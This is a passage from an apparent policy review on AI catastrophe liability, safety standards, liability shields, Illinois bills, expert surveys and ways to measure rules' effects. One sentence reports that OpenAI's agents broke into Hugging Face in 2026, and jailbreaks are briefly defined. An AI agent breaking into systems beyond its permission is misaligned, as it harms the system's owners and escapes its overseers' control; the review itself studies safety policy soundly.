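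Shavell illustrates this with harms spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If the companies are also liable, have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70. Every company that would cause more than about $13,000 of harm then voluntarily spends more than $70.

If the companies have only $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing. The most dangerous company expects to pay $30,000, or 30%, of a $100,000 harm, which is too little to make it exceed the standard. A developer with $50 billion in assets would pay at most 5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The 30% figure comes from an invented example and isn't a general threshold, but the comparison suggests that preventing the largest harms would depend almost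 entirely on a good safety standard. The same developer could pay for a $10 billion harm in full, so liability could still make it do more than the standard requires to prevent a harm of that size.

In an extended version of the model, the regulator also knows something about the danger that the companies do not. If the danger is much greater than the companies think, the regulator should set a high standard, and liability may add nothing. If the danger is much smaller than they think, liability alone is best, because the companies are already worried enough. The classified test that the NSA and other agencies are building could give US officials this kind of knowledge about AI models.

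Strict liability can also correct a weakness of most safety standards. A standard usually specifies how carefully a company must do something but lets the company decide whether to do it at all. After three months of testing, the worm-writing model still has an expected harm of $500 million. If releasing it were worth only $200 million to the developer and its customers together, society would be better off without the release. A developer that had met the standard and owed no damages would release it anyway. Under strict liability, a developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay $250 million in damages, which is more than the release is worth, and would hold the model back.

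### Mandatory testing, with liability or with approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a single developer that decides how novel to make an algorithm, whether to test it on a few users and whether to release it to everyone. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their effects on other people are less certain. The developer suffers any harm only as one member of the public. The economists assumed that even a tiny test would reveal exactly how harmful the algorithm is.

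They found that requiring official approval would not be enough. Even if a regulator blocked every algorithm whose harm outweighed its benefits, the developer would still build algorithms that were too novel, because it would earn the full value of those that passed and bear very little of the harm they did. Unlimited liability would solve this problem by making the developer bear all of the harm, but liability limited to the developer's revenue would not solve it.

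Suppose a developer expects $1 billion in revenue from an algorithm that has a 10% chance of doing $30 billion of harm. The expected harm is $3 billion, but the developer can lose only its revenue, so it expects to pay $100 million and releases the algorithm untested. If the law requires a test first and the test reveals the harm, the developer has nothing to gain from a release, because it would have to hand over everything it earned. If the test shows that the algorithm is harmless, the developer releases it. Mandatory testing and limited liability together lead to the right decision without an official having to approve it. The only drawback is the delay, which Guerreiro and colleagues expected to be short compared with the time an algorithm stays in use.

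This result depends on the test being conclusive. If the test only lowered the chance of harm from 10% to 5%, the expected harm would still be $1.5 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only $50 million and would release the algorithm. Tests for catastrophic AI risk are usually inconclusive in this way.

In a later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assumed that some uncertainty remains after testing, that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm, and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is. Under these assumptions, even a developer that could pay for all the harm it causes takes too much risk, because it relies on its own low estimate of the damages. A tax on expected harm could correct this if the regulator knew what the developer believed. But the correct tax is higher for optimists, so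 developers would pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend a two-stage process. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a test on a limited number of users. It then uses the results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of limited release, in which Anthropic voluntarily gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026. The proposed regulator could require such a limit.

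Approval works in the later model partly because the developer has already built its algorithm. In the 2023 version, approval failed because the developer chose what to build. The later version omits that choice, so it does not resolve the earlier objection. A regulator that judges only finished AI models might still encourage developers to build ones that are too dangerous, and some of those could do harm inside the company before anyone applies for approval.

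The later model also measures success by the regulator's own beliefs about the risk. If the officials are wrong and the developer is right, the two-stage process enforces the officials' mistake. It assumes too that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a test on 1% of the population does 1% of the harm. But a single malicious tester could launch a computer worm, and nobody can recall a model whose weights have been published or stolen.

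Guerreiro and colleagues accept that the best policy depends on which problem is worst in practice. They expect liability to work well when developers know much more than officials, both groups broadly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

### Research into ordinary and extreme failures

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, studied partly autonomous products, such as self-driving cars. These products cause ordinary accidents, but they may also carry a risk of harm so large that no company could pay for it. The company chooses how much autonomy to give the product and what kind of safety research to do.

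Chen and Hua found that society can benefit when courts charge companies more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents, because the extra charge discourages them from giving products too much autonomy. This can be true even if the charge also reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can achieve the best outcome when research makes the product safer in general, but not when companies can direct research specifically at the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can perform better in the latter case.

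A carmaker that pays double damages for ordinary crashes has a reason to develop better sensors, because they would reduce what it pays. It would save almost nothing by developing software that stops a hacker from taking over every car at once, because that software would prevent a disaster but hardly any ordinary crashes. Weil's proposal for near misses has the same limitation. This is serious because much of the research that matters most for AI catastrophes, such as work on securing model weights or screening out requests about pathogens, targets a particular extreme risk.

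### Passing safety costs through the supply chain

Many companies build products on a model that another company provides, so lawmakers also have to decide which of them should be responsible for harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might offer customers bad legal advice. The agencies pay for such accidents, but the provider still has a reason to make its model safer, because it can then charge them more for access.

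The provider may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that $5 million of safety training would save ten agencies $1 million each. If the provider could recover only 40% of those savings through higher fees, it would receive $4 million, which is less than the training costs, so it would not do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for it, but each negotiates its own fee. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider could help. The agencies, however, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because they compete with each other.

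In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the provider liable instead of the agencies and gets a similar outcome, because the provider can pass on some of its liability costs when the two sides negotiate fees. For small, predictable accidents, the choice of whom to sue may therefore matter less than it seems.

This conclusion does not apply to catastrophes, which Tsoy deliberately excludes. Tsoy assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as the companies add safety training data, but researchers can measure this pattern only for frequent errors. The agencies also pay for safety because accidents cost them money. They would have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic if its victims were not their customers and neither they nor the provider could cover its costs.

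Using a model of one provider and one firm that adapts the provider's technology, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in 2025 that a weak safety standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the firm. Suppose that without regulation the provider does six units of safety work and the firm does four. A law that makes the firm responsible for reaching nine units might let the provider cut its own work to three, because the firm would have to do the other six. The product would then have nine units of safety instead of ten.

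Tsoy's model does not produce this effect. In it, a standard below what the firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one increases investment in safety, although a very strict standard might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which treats safety costs more simply and does not directly include competition and bargaining. Neither study tested its predictions against real companies. The possibility of backfiring is still a reason to place safety duties on the frontier developer itself, as California and the EU do.

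### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the developer knows and how much of the harm it would pay for. In the 2023 model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer learns everything from a test, so even limited liability leads it to the right decision about release. In their 2026 model, the developer remains uncertain and too optimistic, and liability fails. Chen and Hua get both results from one model by changing which risk the research reduces. In Tsoy's model, the provider cares about safety because its customers pay for accidents.

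For catastrophic AI harm, the less favourable assumptions seem more realistic. Tests are inconclusive, some developers are probably too optimistic, the damage could exceed what they own, and most victims would be strangers. Under these assumptions, rules that apply before release do better in the models.

However, the models also make favorable assumptions about regulators. Shavell's regulator knows how dangerous the average company is, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator can interpret test results as well as the developer can. Real officials have far fewer experts than the companies they supervise, so the models are better evidence of what a capable regulator could achieve than of what an actual one would. Economists derived all these results from assumptions, and none of the results shows how an AI developer has responded to a law.

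### Rules as evidence and rules as a defence

Courts already combine regulation with liability when they treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. But Shavell notes that a company can generally still be liable for harm even if it obeyed the regulations.

This asymmetry allows the regulator in Shavell's example to set its standard at $70. If compliance were a complete defence, no company would have a financial reason to spend more than $70, and the regulator would have to raise the standard to $86.12 again. A legislature that protects compliant companies from lawsuits therefore needs a stricter standard than a legislature that does not.

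Some proposals would nevertheless offer developers such protection, known as a safe harbour or liability shield. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that governments license private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly, and the government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that neglected its job. Kierans and colleagues would instead link certification to a cap on liability, so a certified developer would still pay part of the damages.

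The worm-writing model shows how these designs would affect a developer with $50 billion in assets. Suppose courts would hold the developer liable for as much as it could pay. Its expected liability is $500 million if it releases the model early and $250 million if it tests for three months first. Testing saves it $250 million and costs $200 million, so it waits. If certification required the three months of testing and removed all liability, waiting would save the full $500 million, twice as much as under liability alone.

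The shield would also remove any reason for the developer to do more. Suppose that another safeguard, costing $60 million, would cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, reducing expected harm to society by $400 million. Without a shield, the developer would buy the safeguard because it would reduce its expected liability by $200 million. With a complete shield, the developer would save nothing by buying it. If liability were instead capped at $20 billion, the developer would save $80 million, which is still more than the safeguard costs.

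A certification shield resembles a negligence rule, since a developer that meets the standard is not liable. The main difference is that a certifier sets the standard in advance, whereas a court decides afterwards what reasonable care would have been. Developers would gain certainty, but the public would depend on the certifier to set a strict enough standard.

### The contest in Illinois

Two of the leading AI companies supported competing bills in Illinois in 2026. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February. According to PPC Land (2026), it covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier developer would not be liable for such a disaster if the developer had published reports on safety, security and transparency and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported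 the bill. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a WIRED report that AI policy experts considered it more extreme than bills OpenAI had backed before.

The bill also specified what a developer's safety protocols and reports had to contain. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, a developer could also meet these requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. The whole law would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

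Anthropic backed SB 3261, which contained no comparable bargain. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 people. Developers would have been liable if a model caused a child's death, physical injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on corporate liability.

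Illinois lawmakers eventually passed a different measure, SB 315. The House approved it 110 to 0, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to The X Radio. It applies to the most capable models from companies with revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes it as nearly identical to the laws in California and New York, except that it also requires large developers to have an independent audit. If Governor Pritzker signs it, Illinois will become the third state with such a law. Neither the California law nor the New York law shields developers from lawsuits.

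The companies' support for SB 315 suggests that OpenAI did not consider a shield essential, at least in one state. It may also have valued consistent rules more than a shield. MultiState reports that OpenAI endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard.

### Whether a shield is worth the price

The economic argument for liability shields starts from the mistakes courts make. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from useful activity, especially when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does. It can then be worthwhile for officials to study the risk in advance and set a safety standard. A company that meets the standard should be immune from lawsuits in some cases and only pay lower damages in others.

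The earlier example of a model that answers questions about medicines shows how this could apply to AI. The feature earns the developer $1 million and does $3 million of harm, but leaves society $8 million better off. If courts wrongly found the developer negligent half the time, it would expect to pay $1.5 million, more than the feature earns, and would remove the feature. With advance approval, the developer would keep it.

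A shield might also improve safety research. Ramakrishnan sees a reason for developers not to investigate dangers, and that reason would be weaker if they could earn protection by running tests and disclosing the results. Lawyers encouraged secrecy in cyber insurance, which suggests that this benefit could be substantial.

For the largest catastrophes, the state would also lose relatively little by exchanging the threat of damages for verified safety measures. That threat barely affects a developer that could pay only 5% of the harm, so the exchange might be worthwhile.

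SB 3444 fitted these arguments poorly. The argument about court errors is strongest for everyday features like the medical answers, but the bill protected developers only from liability for mass disasters. Its protection began at $1 billion of property damage, although the largest developers could pay for harms many times that size. A company that carelessly did $900 million of damage would owe compensation, but if it did $1.1 billion, it might owe nothing unless the victims could prove recklessness.

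The bill's conditions were also weaker than certification. If the developer of the worm-writing model published a safety protocol that did not promise three months of testing, it could release the model early and keep its protection, unless a court found the decision reckless. Requiring developers to publish reports helps outsiders judge them, but removing developers' liability takes away one way for outsiders to act on what they learn. Insurers, for example, would have less reason to read the reports if they no longer had to pay for the disasters.

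The bill would not have ruled out Weil's proposal, because most near misses do too little damage to count as critical harms. Victims in the drug trial could still have sued. But a court might hesitate to award them $2 billion for the risk of a catastrophe if the developer would legally owe nothing for the catastrophe itself.

Ball's certification scheme avoids many of these problems, but it relies on certifiers to be strict. If certifiers compete for developers' business, they face the same temptation to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat, who were dishonest even though they risked losing their certificates.

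A voluntary shield from lawsuits is worth only as much as the developer would otherwise expect to pay, so a company with few assets has little reason to earn one. A start-up with $1 billion and an equally dangerous model would expect to lose $10 million if it released the model early, so it would not accept a delay costing $200 million to avoid that liability. Even the developer with $50 billion would expect to lose only $250 million from a 0.5% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it would turn down a shield that required a $1 billion precaution. A legislature that wanted such precautions would have to require them or help pay for them.

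## What surveys of experts and forecasts say about effectiveness

Economic models of AI policy need numbers for how often a test finds a danger and how much a safeguard reduces that danger. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI catastrophes, so researchers have asked experts to estimate them or to say which policies look most promising.

Several of these studies use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds without meeting. Between rounds, the organisers show them how the group answered and the reasons people gave, without names, and the experts can revise their ratings. Anonymity weakens the influence of famous colleagues, but experts may still conform to the majority. For example, an expert who rated the feasibility of mandatory audits at 4 out of 5 might learn that most of the others chose 2 because they expect Congress to block such audits. The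 expert might then lower the rating because the argument is convincing, or just to avoid being the odd one out.

### Why audits ranked near the bottom and near the top

For the RAND study, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 American experts which of 11 categories of legal and policy measures would give developers incentives that make a catastrophe less likely. The experts favoured incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. RAND's key findings do not place liability in either group. The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round they were more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures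 within five to ten years.

The website ThinkTankWeekly, in a summary of the report by Romanosky and colleagues, gives average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for measures aimed at developers, 3.0 for those aimed at non-malicious users and 2.3 for those aimed at malicious users. This order fits the legal analysis, since a terrorist has little reason to fear a lawsuit or a fine. The summary lists 16 experts instead of 24 without explaining why. The lower number may include only those who finished all three rounds.

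Experts thought much better of audits in an earlier survey, from 2024. Researchers asked 76 specialists about 27 measures against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. The top three were third-party audits before a model's release, risk assessments before release, and a combination of incident reports and shared security information. More than 60% agreed that these measures would be effective in each of four areas of risk.

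Much of the contrast comes from different definitions of feasibility. The specialists in 2024 judged whether a measure was technically feasible, while RAND's experts also considered American politics. For example, a mandatory audit might halve the risk of a catastrophe but have a 10% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary standard might cut the risk by a tenth but have an 80% chance of adoption. The expected reduction in risk would be 5% for the audit and 8% for the standard, so experts who considered politics would rank the standard higher, while those who ignored politics would rank the audit much higher. A legislator deciding how to vote should give more weight to the ranking that ignores politics, because the vote itself helps determine whether the audit becomes law.

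Politics may not explain the whole difference. RAND reports doubts about desirability as well as feasibility, so some of its experts might have opposed mandatory audits even if Congress had been eager to require them. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, however, the experts found nearly all the categories desirable, which is hard to reconcile with RAND's own account. RAND's experts were also rating government-imposed audits, while the specialists in 2024 could have been picturing audits that a company arranges for itself, with less paperwork and less risk of a badly written law.

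Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, during the two months in which RAND surveyed its experts. The experts' growing scepticism about feasibility could have come from the news as easily as from one another's arguments. Some of that scepticism already looks dated, since Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement in 2026, but the panel has been right so far about federal action.

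*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a European study, surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and others over two rounds in mid-2024. It used a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that looks for disagreements instead of trying to resolve them. Of those who answered a question about strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade, 86% considered it desirable and only 28% considered it likely.

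In the second round, 80% of the European experts disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Only one participant in that round came from industry. The result seems to contradict the American preference for voluntary standards, though someone could consider such standards inadequate and still think they are the best that Washington would accept. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as technology changed, the experts gave the highest rating to adequate resources for the authorities that enforce it.

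### How much experts expect mitigation to help

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger Delphi study in which experts estimated the probability of catastrophe with and without further precautions. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

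The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 12% chance if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers.

These figures provide little information about liability, audits or regulation in particular. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured strict licensing and another a few more safety tests. The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, but the researchers did not ask them which measures would work.

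The absolute numbers are probably less reliable than the proportions. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. If both of the experts' figures for dangerous capabilities were twice as high as they should be, mitigation would reduce the risk from 10.75% to 6%. That would still be a 44% reduction, but a benefit of 4.75 percentage points instead of 9.5. The proportion would also be wrong if worried respondents had more faith in safety measures than other people do.

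Statistical precision does not protect against such errors. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% estimate runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which describes how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. A panel ten times as large would give a narrower interval even if all its members had made the same mistake. Likewise, the fall in expected harm between the two scenarios was statistically significant for all 24 risks, which means the experts consistently expected mitigation to help.

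Such surveys are also not fully independent of other research on AI policy. Many contributors to the study by Saeri and colleagues also served as its experts, and the contributors include Trout, who developed the case for compulsory insurance, and Alhajjar, who helped run the RAND study.

### A forecast with named safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about specific precautions for its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%.

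When the experts supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate rose to 1.25%. It dropped to 0.4% when they also supposed two sets of safeguards. In the first, AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. In the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

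On these figures the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, cutting the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year. This is one of the few numerical estimates of how much a set of precautions would reduce a catastrophic risk from AI.

The experts assumed the precautions were already in place and estimated only how those precautions would affect the risk of harm. They did not forecast whether the threat of a lawsuit, an auditor or a regulator would make an AI company guard its model properly. Part of the expected benefit also comes from regulating suppliers of genetic material rather than AI companies. A legislator who cited the result to defend an AI liability law would still have to show that the law would produce the safeguards.

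Comparing medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.1%, 1.25% and 1.3%, and the risk with safeguards at 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.3%. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, yet two of the three experts expect the safeguards to do nothing. Researchers have to calculate the change in each expert's estimate to find out how many expect a benefit.

A forecast of risk under a given policy may also reflect the reasons for adopting that policy. If governments usually pass strict laws after a frightening incident, a forecaster could sensibly forecast a higher risk with a strict law than without one, even if they believe the law helps. The Forecasting Research Institute reduced this problem by specifying what AI could do before introducing the safeguards. Some of the problem could remain, because a forecaster might still assume that governments that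 require screening are also better prepared for epidemics.

### How far forecasters disagree

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later survey by the same institute, in which 77 forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of them said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

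Such a wide range makes it hard to decide how much to spend on precautions. A safeguard that halved the risk of a $1 trillion outbreak would be worth $25 million a year at the lower estimate and $5 billion a year at the higher one. Two well-informed officials could therefore agree on how well a safeguard works but disagree on whether to require it.

### Checking forecasts against results

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check this for forecasts of them, so researchers test forecasters on related questions whose answers will be known soon.

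Most participants in the 2025 study expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The median expert had said that the annual risk of an epidemic would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. After o3 had done so, the forecasters in the later survey still gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different group and answered a slightly different question, so the gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason for caution about forecasts of what people will believe once some condition is met.

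The later survey included a second test. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

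| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was small enough to be due to chance. Forecasters had thus overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory, while the earlier group of forecasters had underestimated how soon it would match experts on written tests. Correcting both forecasts for a general tendency to overestimate AI, or to underestimate it, would have made one of them less accurate.

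The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The choice of panel members can also affect estimates of catastrophe. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The policy surveys relied mainly on specialists.

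Learning the trial's result changed the forecasters' estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some of the narrowing may have come from following the group.

Neither test involved a policy, but researchers could design one that did. Before a law took effect, a panel could predict how many incidents developers would report under it, or how long skilled testers would need to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers could score these forecasts within a year or two. Scoring a prediction of the law's effect is harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

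Randomised experiments solve that problem by providing both outcomes at once. Researchers could describe the pollution audits in Gujarat to experts who had never heard of them, and ask how much false reporting fell when the plants no longer chose and paid their auditors. Experts who came close to the actual figure, 80%, would have shown some understanding of auditors' incentives. But this would not test their estimates of how much an audit reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic.

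## Estimating the effect of a rule on a disaster that has not happened

If catastrophes are rare, even a century without one is weak evidence that a rule prevents them. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that a good rule would halve it. The chance of a century without a catastrophe is 0.99^100, or about 37%, if the rule does nothing, and 0.995^100, or about 61%, if it works. Such a century is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if the rule works. Someone who began 50% confident that the rule works should end the century about 62% confident.

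It would take almost 600 years without a catastrophe to reach 95% confidence that the rule had halved the risk. Even if the rule had eliminated the risk, a century without a catastrophe would be only 2.7 times as likely as under a rule that had no effect. A catastrophe in the first year would not settle the question either, because it would be only twice as likely under a rule that had no effect as under one that halved the risk. An observer who began undecided should still give the rule a one-in-three chance of having halved the risk.

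Medical researchers learn about rare side effects by following thousands of patients at once, but there are only about five frontier developers. If each had an independent 1% annual risk of causing a disaster, 20 years of observation would provide 100 developer-years of data, in which we would expect about one disaster. Their risks are not independent, however, because they use similar methods and face the same criminals.

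The technology will change over 20 years, let alone 600. If more capable models raised the underlying risk from 1% to 3% while a rule halved it, the risk would be 1.5%. Anyone who compared the years before and after the rule would conclude that it had increased the risk.

Rules and shocks also arrive close together. In 2026 the same few developers came under SB 53 in January, saw OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July and became subject to European fines in August, and several of them signed the White House accord in September. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September three state legislators from California, New York and Illinois also urged the developers to jointly negotiate a pace of development. If they became more careful that autumn, no statistical method could determine how much each event contributed.

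### Counting near misses

Researchers therefore look for something that happens more often than catastrophes and changes when the risk changes. Near misses are the most natural candidate. If a developer lost control of its models 80 times a year and that number fell to 40 after a rule took effect, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop, because it would seldom move such a count by more than about 18.

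Using reported incidents to estimate a rule's effect on catastrophes requires two assumptions. The first is that incidents and catastrophes have common causes, which Weil's proposal for punitive damages for near misses also assumes. The second is that people report the same share of incidents before and after the rule, but a disclosure law is meant to change that share. If a developer had 80 incidents before the law and reported a tenth of them, then had 40 afterward and reported half, the public count would rise from 8 to 20 although the number of incidents had halved.

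From January 2027, SB 53 will require California's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The report's figures will be anonymised and added together, so researchers will not be able to compare developers or check whether a single company accounts for a change.

### Watching what people do when a law takes effect

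Researchers can also look for changes in behaviour around the date a law starts to apply. About a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched the public pages of Hugging Face, where developers share models, data and applications (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). They found that 1,394 of more than 4.2 million documentation pages (0.033%) mentioned the AI Act.

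About four-fifths of those pages made a claim about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two that did not explain how the owner complied. Some owners passed responsibility to users. One argued that the Act did not cover a model because its training used too few computing operations, citing a threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also looked for complaints and found 15 discussions that alleged violations, ten of them started by one person.

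The study is useful evidence about whether people know about a rule and understand it, which are early steps between the rule and its effect. It can't show how many people complied, because a company may handle a legal matter privately, the AI Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, and anyone can copy a sentence about the Act into a page without complying. Most of these pages also belong to people who will never train a frontier model.

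### Comparing places with and without a rule

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if it includes a place where the rule did not apply. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy and later lifted the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to study programmers, comparing the activity of Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub with that of users in France or Portugal. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. As an invented example, if Italian output fell by 10% during the ban and French output fell by 2% over the same weeks, the estimated effect would be a fall of eight percentage points.

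This comparison works only if the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, and if the ban stopped Italians from using ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns of problems with a similar study: the ban was short, some programmers may never have used ChatGPT, and others may have used a virtual private network to get around the ban. The outcome measured was also how much software people wrote, which they do every week, rather than harm.

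Differences between US state laws offer a larger experiment. About half the states have passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI-generated election material or require campaigns to label it. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and social media posts from 2023 to 2025 for 12,977 candidates, and used detection software to estimate how much of the material was AI-generated. They compared candidates in each state before and after its law took effect, using other states to allow for the general rise in AI use. They also adjusted for party, funding, incumbency and the political leaning of the district.

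Gueorguieva and colleagues found no association between the state laws and the amount of AI content across all offices (-0.018 on their transformed scale, 95% confidence interval -0.059 to 0.023). Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content when a state law applied (-0.035, interval -0.064 to -0.005), but candidates for state and municipal office showed no detectable difference. The researchers caution that even the federal result is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Testing three kinds of office separately gives roughly a 14% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck.

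A separate regression, which relied partly on differences between states, gave estimates in the opposite direction. Candidates under disclosure laws used about 6% more AI content than candidates in states without a law, and those under prohibitions used about 15% more. States with more AI in their campaigns may have been quicker to legislate, much as states with more chemical spills seem to have been quicker to adopt strict liability. The laws also mostly target deceptive material, while the software detected AI-generated material of any kind, so a law could have stopped every deceptive video without changing the result much.

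For frontier developers, the main problem is finding a comparison group that the rule doesn't affect. A company that builds a safeguard to satisfy European law may well install it everywhere, because running one model is simpler than running two. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites an analysis of almost 3,000 companies. In that analysis, nearly half of the companies that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. If the Act made American and European models safer by the same amount, a researcher who used America as the comparison group would estimate its effect as zero.

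### Share prices

Economists can also measure how investors react to news of a rule. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns. The economists think this is because experience with European regulation helps a company cope with the new rules.

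An event study of this kind assumes that investors understood the proposal and had not expected it, and that no other news moved the same shares. It also measures a company's value to its owners, which may have little to do with safety. A share price could rise because a law makes accidents less likely, or because the law keeps out competitors.

The effect may also be too small to detect. For the developer with $50 billion in assets, the precaution that was worth $4 billion to the public saved the company only $200 million, or 0.4% of its assets. Ordinary daily movements in the share price could easily mask a change of that size.

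### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

The last substitute is to break a catastrophe into steps, estimate each one, and multiply. For example, suppose that criminals make ten serious attempts a year to build a weapon with an AI model's help. The model's safeguards fail in 10% of attempts, 20% of the criminals who get help manage to build the weapon, and 5% of the weapons cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

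10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

which is a risk of about 1%. A rule that reduced the failure rate of the safeguards from 10% to 5% would halve the risk.

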